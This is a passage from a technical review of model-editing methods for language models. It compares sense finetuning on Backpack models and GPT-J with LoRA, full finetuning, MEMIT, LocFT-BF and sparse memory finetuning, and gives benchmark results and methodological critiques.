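LoRA with a KL penalty draws little on research into how models work internally, yet it did well against a method designed for precise changes. In the thesis, Hewitt thinks this calls into question how much we have gained from such insight, and says of finetuning's success, "It's not satisfying, but it is effective." The thesis similarly concludes that the best current methods for controlling language models are largely not motivated by an understanding of how the models work.

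The results with marked subjects count against this reading. The idea that a fact is best edited at the last token of its subject came from studying Transformer internals, and using it properly improved results on capitals by about 18 points. The choice to apply LoRA to feed-forward matrices in this experiment also drew on some insight of this kind.

Later work on finetuning gives Hewitt more support. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that ordinary finetuning can match or beat specialized editors at making many edits at once, given two small modifications, one of which is to train only on the tokens of the new answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, published at ICLR 2026, that finetuning had a bad reputation in model editing because researchers had implemented it badly. The usual code trained on one fact until the model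 had learned it, then moved on to the next and never returned, so later edits overwrote earlier ones. Yang and colleagues restored the normal procedure of passing through the whole set of facts repeatedly.

On 1,000 facts from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, this change alone raised one finetuning method's success on Llama-3-8B from 75.3% to 99.7%. The success of AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, rose from 3.8% to 90.5%. Two other finetuning variants hardly improved, one of them because it trained only on the last token of each answer. The model's general ability still suffered until the researchers also updated it on batches of facts instead of one fact at a time. Hewitt and colleagues had already made repeated passes through all their examples, which may be part of why finetuning did better in their test than in most earlier work.

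Yang and colleagues then asked which weights to train. They tried 160 locations in Llama-3-8B, covering five choices of module in each of 32 layers. Almost any location could store the new facts, which weakens the case for methods that begin by locating where a fact is stored. But edits carried over to paraphrases best when made in early layers, around 3 to 8, the same range that causal tracing had picked out in GPT-J. General ability held up better when the edits were in later layers. The researchers prioritized general ability and chose to train one matrix in layer 22. They also tried training several layers or the whole model, but both gave poor results, which is consistent with full finetuning coming last on Pythia.

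They compared the resulting method, LocFT-BF, with six specialized editors on three models and three datasets, making 3,000 edits each time and scoring the models' freely generated answers. LocFT-BF had the highest success rate in all nine combinations, beating the runner-up by an average of 33.7 points. The results for Llama-3-8B on two of the datasets include three newer editors: AlphaEdit, which modifies MEMIT to protect existing knowledge; RLEdit, which trains a second network to propose the changes; and UltraEdit, which calculates them directly.

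| Method | ZsRE: success, % | ZsRE: paraphrases, % | CounterFact: success, % | CounterFact: irrelevant text in front, % | General ability after ZsRE edits (57.3 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 99.7 | 33.2 | 57.0 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 65.3 | 33.2 | 57.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 94.3 | 39.9 | 54.7 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 | 22.7 | 68.3 | 31.2 | 55.9 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 71.9 | 48.5 | 25.7 |

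LocFT-BF also kept near-perfect edit success and preserved the model's general ability through 100,000 edits, whereas with RLEdit and UltraEdit, general ability fell sharply beyond 20,000. On a 72-billion-parameter model, LocFT-BF made 1,000 edits with about 99% success.

The comparison disadvantages MEMIT, which appears to have received its edits in successive batches, while LocFT-BF could revisit all of them. MEMIT is known to deteriorate when edits are made in sequence. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that as MEMIT edited GPT-J one fact at a time, its edits increasingly disturbed other facts.

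LocFT-BF's weakness on CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts, matters more for the 2024 canonical-example test. On CounterFact's harder prompts, which put irrelevant text before the question, LocFT-BF fell to 33.2% on Llama-3-8B, behind MEMIT at 48.5%. On Qwen2.5-7B, LocFT-BF scored 11.8% and MEMIT 40.9%. Yang and colleagues point out that MEMIT prepares for such prompts by training with random text in front, and that finetuning could do the same. For now, their method is weakest when an edited fact has to hold in a new context, which is most of what the canonical-example test requires.

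Their results also don't show that finetuning is precise in Hewitt's sense. They measured side effects by average accuracy on five benchmarks, including school mathematics and translation. An edit could probably raise the loss on general text by far more than 0.01% without noticeably changing that average. All three datasets consist of facts, so the results leave open whether better finetuning would help with stereotypes, where every method failed on Pythia.

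## Sense finetuning and its results on the Backpack and GPT-J

Full finetuning, LoRA and MEMIT change weights that many words share. In a Backpack, an editor can change the sense vectors of a single word, as Hewitt and colleagues did by hand in 2023 for "nurse" and "MacBook". Their 2024 method, sense finetuning, automates this by using a formula to pick the sense vectors and gradient descent to change them.

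### Choosing the senses

The method first runs the unedited Backpack on each canonical example and records how much weight every sense receives in predicting the continuation. It then gives each sense $c$ a score:

$$\text{importance}(c)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y^A|}\alpha_{tc}+\sum_{t=1}^{|y^B|}\alpha_{tc}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{|x|}\alpha_{tc}\Bigr]$$

Here $\alpha_{tc}$ is the context weight of the sense in predicting token $t$, and the last term is the sense's average total weight in a passage of general text. Only senses of words in the example can score above zero. An example about a capital has about ten tokens, so at most about 160 of the 804,112 senses are candidates.

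The multiplier $\lambda$ was usually 1,000, so even slight use in general text counts heavily against a sense. With invented numbers, a sense of "of" that has a weight of 0.3 in the example and a total weight of 2 in an average passage scores about −2,000. A sense of a rare name that has a weight of 0.2 in the example and averages 0.00001 elsewhere scores 0.19. The rule therefore tends to pick senses of rare words, and in a sentence about a capital, the rarest word before the answer is usually the country. Sense finetuning can thus often find the subject from word statistics, whereas MEMIT needed someone to mark it.

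The method selects the 5 to 12 highest-scoring senses for each example, with the number set by the hyperparameter search. It trains all the selected senses together and freezes nearly everything else, including every parameter that affects the context weights. With eight senses per example, it trains at most 952 vectors for 119 capitals, about 0.1% of the total.

The score does not reflect what a sense contains. Sense finetuning can work without this information because it trains new content into whichever senses it selects, but the omission would be a serious flaw in a method that only strengthened existing senses. Cruz and Aji tried such a method on the sense pathway they had added to SmolLM2, boosting one sense by 20% to make suitable substitutes for a word more probable. Over 5,161 cases, picking the sense with the largest contribution worked 49.6% of the time, no better than chance,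 while picking one that favoured the model's own top predictions worked 89.8% of the time.

Because one network generates all the senses, adjusting it to change a sense of "Nauru" would also change the senses of other words. Hewitt and colleagues therefore keep the network fixed and learn a separate correction for each selected sense, which the edited model adds to the network's output. Correcting 952 senses takes about 730,000 extra parameters.

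### What training writes into a sense

When the task is to make a continuation more probable, the gradient of the task loss with respect to a sense, for one example, is

$$\nabla_c\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t}\alpha_{tc}\Bigl(E_{y_t}-\sum_{w}p(w\mid x,y_{<t})\,E_w\Bigr)$$

$E_{y_t}$ is the embedding of the right token. The inner sum is the average embedding of all tokens, weighted by the probabilities the model currently assigns them. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the sense moves towards the right token's embedding and away from the average. Senses with more weight move further. The steps shrink as the model learns, because the average approaches the right token's embedding.

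For a stereotype, the direction reverses. For pronouns, the average prediction cancels out, and the sense moves along the difference between the embeddings of "he" and "she", in the direction that makes their probabilities more equal.

The paper illustrates the method with "The capital of Nauru is Yaren". The tokenizer splits "Nauru" into fragments, and the formula selects senses of the fragment "aur". Training raises these senses' scores for "Y" and "aren", the two pieces of "Yaren".

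Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "Yaren" is a single token with a probability of 5%, and that training raises one sense's score for it by 10. Where the context gives that sense a weight of 0.2, the logit of "Yaren" rises by 2, which multiplies its odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4:

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times e^{2}\approx 0.39,\qquad \frac{0.39}{1+0.39}\approx 0.28$$

The probability is now 28%, above the 20% threshold for capitals. Where the context weight is only 0.02, the same edit adds 0.2 to the logit, which raises a probability of 5% to about 6%. The edit has no effect on text that doesn't contain "aur".

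Real edits are less precise than this because the tokenizer splits some words into fragments. Raising the score of "Y" also makes every other word that begins with that token more likely, and editing the senses of "aur" affects every other name that contains that token. Only the context weights can limit these effects.

After training on "The sheriff said", senses of "sheriff" give higher scores to words like "her". The model still seems able to copy "his" if the text has already used it, because the edit changes neither the earlier pronoun's senses nor the context weights. Sense finetuning did no measurable damage on the hard negatives for pronouns at any of the three loss limits.

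### Results on the Backpack

Hewitt and colleagues tested the method on the 170M Backpack of 2023. They tried 25 random settings for each method and task, compared with ten on Pythia. The unedited model had an average success rate of 29.6% over the six tasks. The average gains, in percentage points, were:

| Loss limit | Sense finetuning | Full finetuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
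| 0.0001 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.00001 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Sense finetuning's advantage lies mostly in how little it disturbs general text. On hard syntax at the loosest limit, all three methods gained about 16 points. At the middle limit, sense finetuning still gained 15.1, while full finetuning fell to 2.4 and LoRA to 1.1. At the strictest limit, the gains by task were:

| Task | Success before, % | Sense finetuning | Full finetuning | LoRA |
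|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns for careers | 9.2 | 12.0 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Hard syntax | 56.4 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Country capitals | 9.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Stereotypes | 76.3 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Company CEOs | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Recent entities | 23.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The pronoun and syntax tasks account for almost four-fifths of the average gain of 4.8 points. The average gain on the other four tasks is 1.6 points. On capitals, the lead over full finetuning is small enough to be chance, since the standard error for full finetuning is 0.4. Although training included the right answer for every country and company, the edited Backpack succeeded on only about 12.5% of the texts about capitals and 4.7% of those about CEOs.

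A word-level method does surprisingly well on verb agreement, and the paper doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that training also changes senses of the verbs themselves. The score adds up weights over the whole continuation, including the words after the verb, and the evaluation sentences reuse the same verbs.

LoRA may have been at a disadvantage on the Backpack. The researchers applied it to the Transformer's feed-forward matrices, and in a Backpack the Transformer only sets the context weights. If they left the separate sense network unchanged, as their description suggests, LoRA could shift weight between existing senses but could not change any of them to favor "Yaren". Full finetuning could change the sense network, which might be another reason it beat LoRA here after losing to it on Pythia.

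On the hard negatives, sense finetuning raised the negative log-probability of the right continuation by an average of 2.2 at the loosest limit, 0.4 at the middle one and 0.0 at the strictest. The other methods did almost no damage on average. Nearly all the harm from sense finetuning came from two tasks. At the loosest limit, the negative log-probability of dictionary definitions of the stereotyped groups rose by 7.2 from 51.9, which makes a typical definition as a whole about 1,300 times less probable. For sentences using the subjects and verbs from the syntax examples, it rose by 5.4.

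The loss limit failed to prevent this damage because it measures loss on general text, and the method selects senses that general text hardly uses. This selection keeps edits away from common words, as intended, but it also puts any damage where the limit is least likely to detect it. The results at the strictest limit are the most convincing because the hard negatives also show almost no damage there.

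### Adding the edits to GPT-J

GPT-J has no sense vectors, so Hewitt and colleagues left it unchanged and added the effect of the Backpack's edits to its output:

$$\log p_{\text{new}}(w)=\log p_{\text{GPT-J}}(w)+\beta\,\bigl[\log p_{\text{edited}}(w)-\log p_{\text{original}}(w)\bigr]+\text{constant}$$

The bracketed term compares the edited Backpack with the original, and the constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The researchers chose GPT-J because the two models must share a vocabulary. They adjusted $\beta$ in steps of 0.1, setting it as close to 1 as the loss limit allowed.

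With $\beta=1$, GPT-J's odds change by the same factor as the Backpack's. In the invented example, the edit multiplied the odds of "Yaren" by 7.4, so if GPT-J gave it 10%, the combined model gives it about 45%. Where the edited and original Backpacks predict the same probabilities, GPT-J's prediction is unchanged. Running both Backpacks takes little more compute than running one, because their context weights are identical and only the final sum differs.

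The formula comes from *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023), which used it to avoid finetuning large models. For example, the paper added the difference between the chat and base versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 to the 70-billion-parameter base model. The small models supplied the tendency to answer questions helpfully, and the large one most of the knowledge. Across three model families, such combinations achieved on average nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that a large finetuned model has over a small one. Hewitt and colleagues use the formula in the opposite direction, to add facts from a small model to a large one.

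GPT-J began with an average success rate of 40.2%. The average gains were:

| Loss limit | GPT-J plus Backpack edits | Full finetuning of GPT-J | LoRA on GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8.3 | 11.5 | 10.8 |
| 0.0001 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| 0.00001 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The combined model came first only at the strictest limit. At the middle limit, its average was close to LoRA's. LoRA gained far more on companies (16.6 points against 1.0) and more on capitals (11.1 against 6.4), while the Backpack edits gained more on syntax (18.1 against 6.2), stereotypes (4.0 against 0.5) and pronouns (5.0 against 2.3). The Backpack edits may have done poorly on companies because of long names. A sense of "Renault" can raise the scores of "Luca", "de" and "Meo", but it raises them all at once, without encoding their order.

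Side effects on the hard negatives were similar to those on the Backpack alone, averaging 2.29 at the loosest limit, 0.53 at the middle one and 0.00 at the strictest. Finetuning GPT-J directly caused no damage on average at any limit. At the two looser limits, LoRA therefore had both larger gains and smaller side effects.

Most edits carried over well from the Backpack to GPT-J. At the strictest limit, scores on the syntax task rose by 10.6 points on the Backpack and 11.9 on GPT-J, and scores on the stereotype task rose by 1.9 on both. The gain on the pronoun task, however, dropped from 12.0 points on the Backpack to 4.7 on GPT-J. Training balances "he" and "she" to correct the Backpack's bias, and the same correction is presumably often too large or too small for GPT-J's.

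Hewitt and colleagues take the result at the strictest limit, 4.1 points against 1.0, as evidence that the small Backpack is more adaptable than GPT-J. But they tried 25 settings per method on the Backpack, using 32-bit numbers, and only ten on GPT-J, using the coarser 16-bit format, in which small updates can disappear. LoRA's gains on companies were 16.0 at the loosest limit, 16.6 at the middle one and 0.0 at the strictest. This sudden drop suggests that none of the ten settings suited the strictest limit, and a wider search might have found one that did.

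The paper introduces the Backpack experiment as a test against full finetuning, LoRA and MEMIT, but the results table has no MEMIT column, and neither does the version in Hewitt's thesis. The GPT-J table also omits MEMIT, although MEMIT's designers had worked on that model. The researchers therefore never compared MEMIT and sense finetuning on the same model. At the middle limit, MEMIT's gains with marked subjects on the largest Pythia model were more than three times those of the Backpack edits on GPT-J for capitals, and more than six times for pronouns. The models differ but are similar in size, and the gaps are large enough that MEMIT would probably do better on these tasks when the subject is known.

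Editing senses inside the large model would remove the need for a separate Backpack. Cruz and Aji did this on a small scale with their added sense pathway, though they only boosted existing senses. They found that changing the best single coordinate of the ordinary hidden state moved the target probabilities about 6.2 times as far as boosting senses did, but with 31 times the KL divergence. They conclude that senses allow more surgical edits. This evidence is weak, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change when changes are small, so a change 6.2 times as large would be expected to produce about 38 times the KL divergence.

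### A similar rule in sparse memory finetuning

Selecting parameters that matter for an example but not for general text also works outside Backpacks. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of rule to a 1.3-billion-parameter model, without citing the Backpack work. They replaced one of the model's feed-forward layers with a memory of a million slots, each holding a key and a value vector. For each token, the layer runs four searches and combines the values of the 32 best-matching keys from each.

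For each batch of new text, the method scores slot $i$ by

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

where $c(i)$ counts how often the batch uses the slot, $B$ is a set of 1,000 batches of general text, and $n_i$ is the number of those that use it. This is TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the words most specific to a document. Training then changes only the values of the highest-scoring slots, 500 of them when learning single facts.

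The model learned 1,000 facts from the trivia question set TriviaQA, one after another. Its F1 score (a measure of overlap with the right answers) on a different set, NaturalQuestions, fell by 11%, compared with 71% with LoRA and 89% with full finetuning. Lin and colleagues also tested the part of their rule that refers to general text. Hewitt and colleagues do not report a similar test of their own rule. When Lin and colleagues ranked slots only by use on the new batch, the model learned about as much but forgot more. With just 50 slots, it also learned less.

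Finetuning memory slots is only partly like sense finetuning. A memory slot is in the middle of the network, and later layers transform its output, so its effect on the logits can't be read directly, as a sense's can. However, which slots the model uses depends on context, so an edit can attach to a phrase instead of a single token. Lin and colleagues also trained on many paraphrases of each fact, and they measured forgetting with benchmark scores, which are much coarser than the loss limits in "Model Editing with Canonical Examples" (2024).

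A group at the University of Michigan has since tried the method on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, an existing model with half a billion parameters. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced some of the model's feed-forward layers with memories and proposed a selection rule based on KL divergence. The rule reduced forgetting on one task but slightly increased it on another. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, found that adding memories beside the original layers worked much better than replacing them. Cruz and Aji had found much the same with senses.

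With the added memories and the KL rule, accuracy on medical exam questions rose by 2.5 points, and perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 13.15 to 12.72. LoRA gained 4.6 points but raised perplexity to 15.47, and full finetuning gained 5.4 points but raised it to 18.91. Replacing the KL rule with TF-IDF reduced the gain to 0.2 points. These results cover one small model and one subject. Gupta and colleagues also did not compare the methods at equal gains, so some of the stability may come from learning less.
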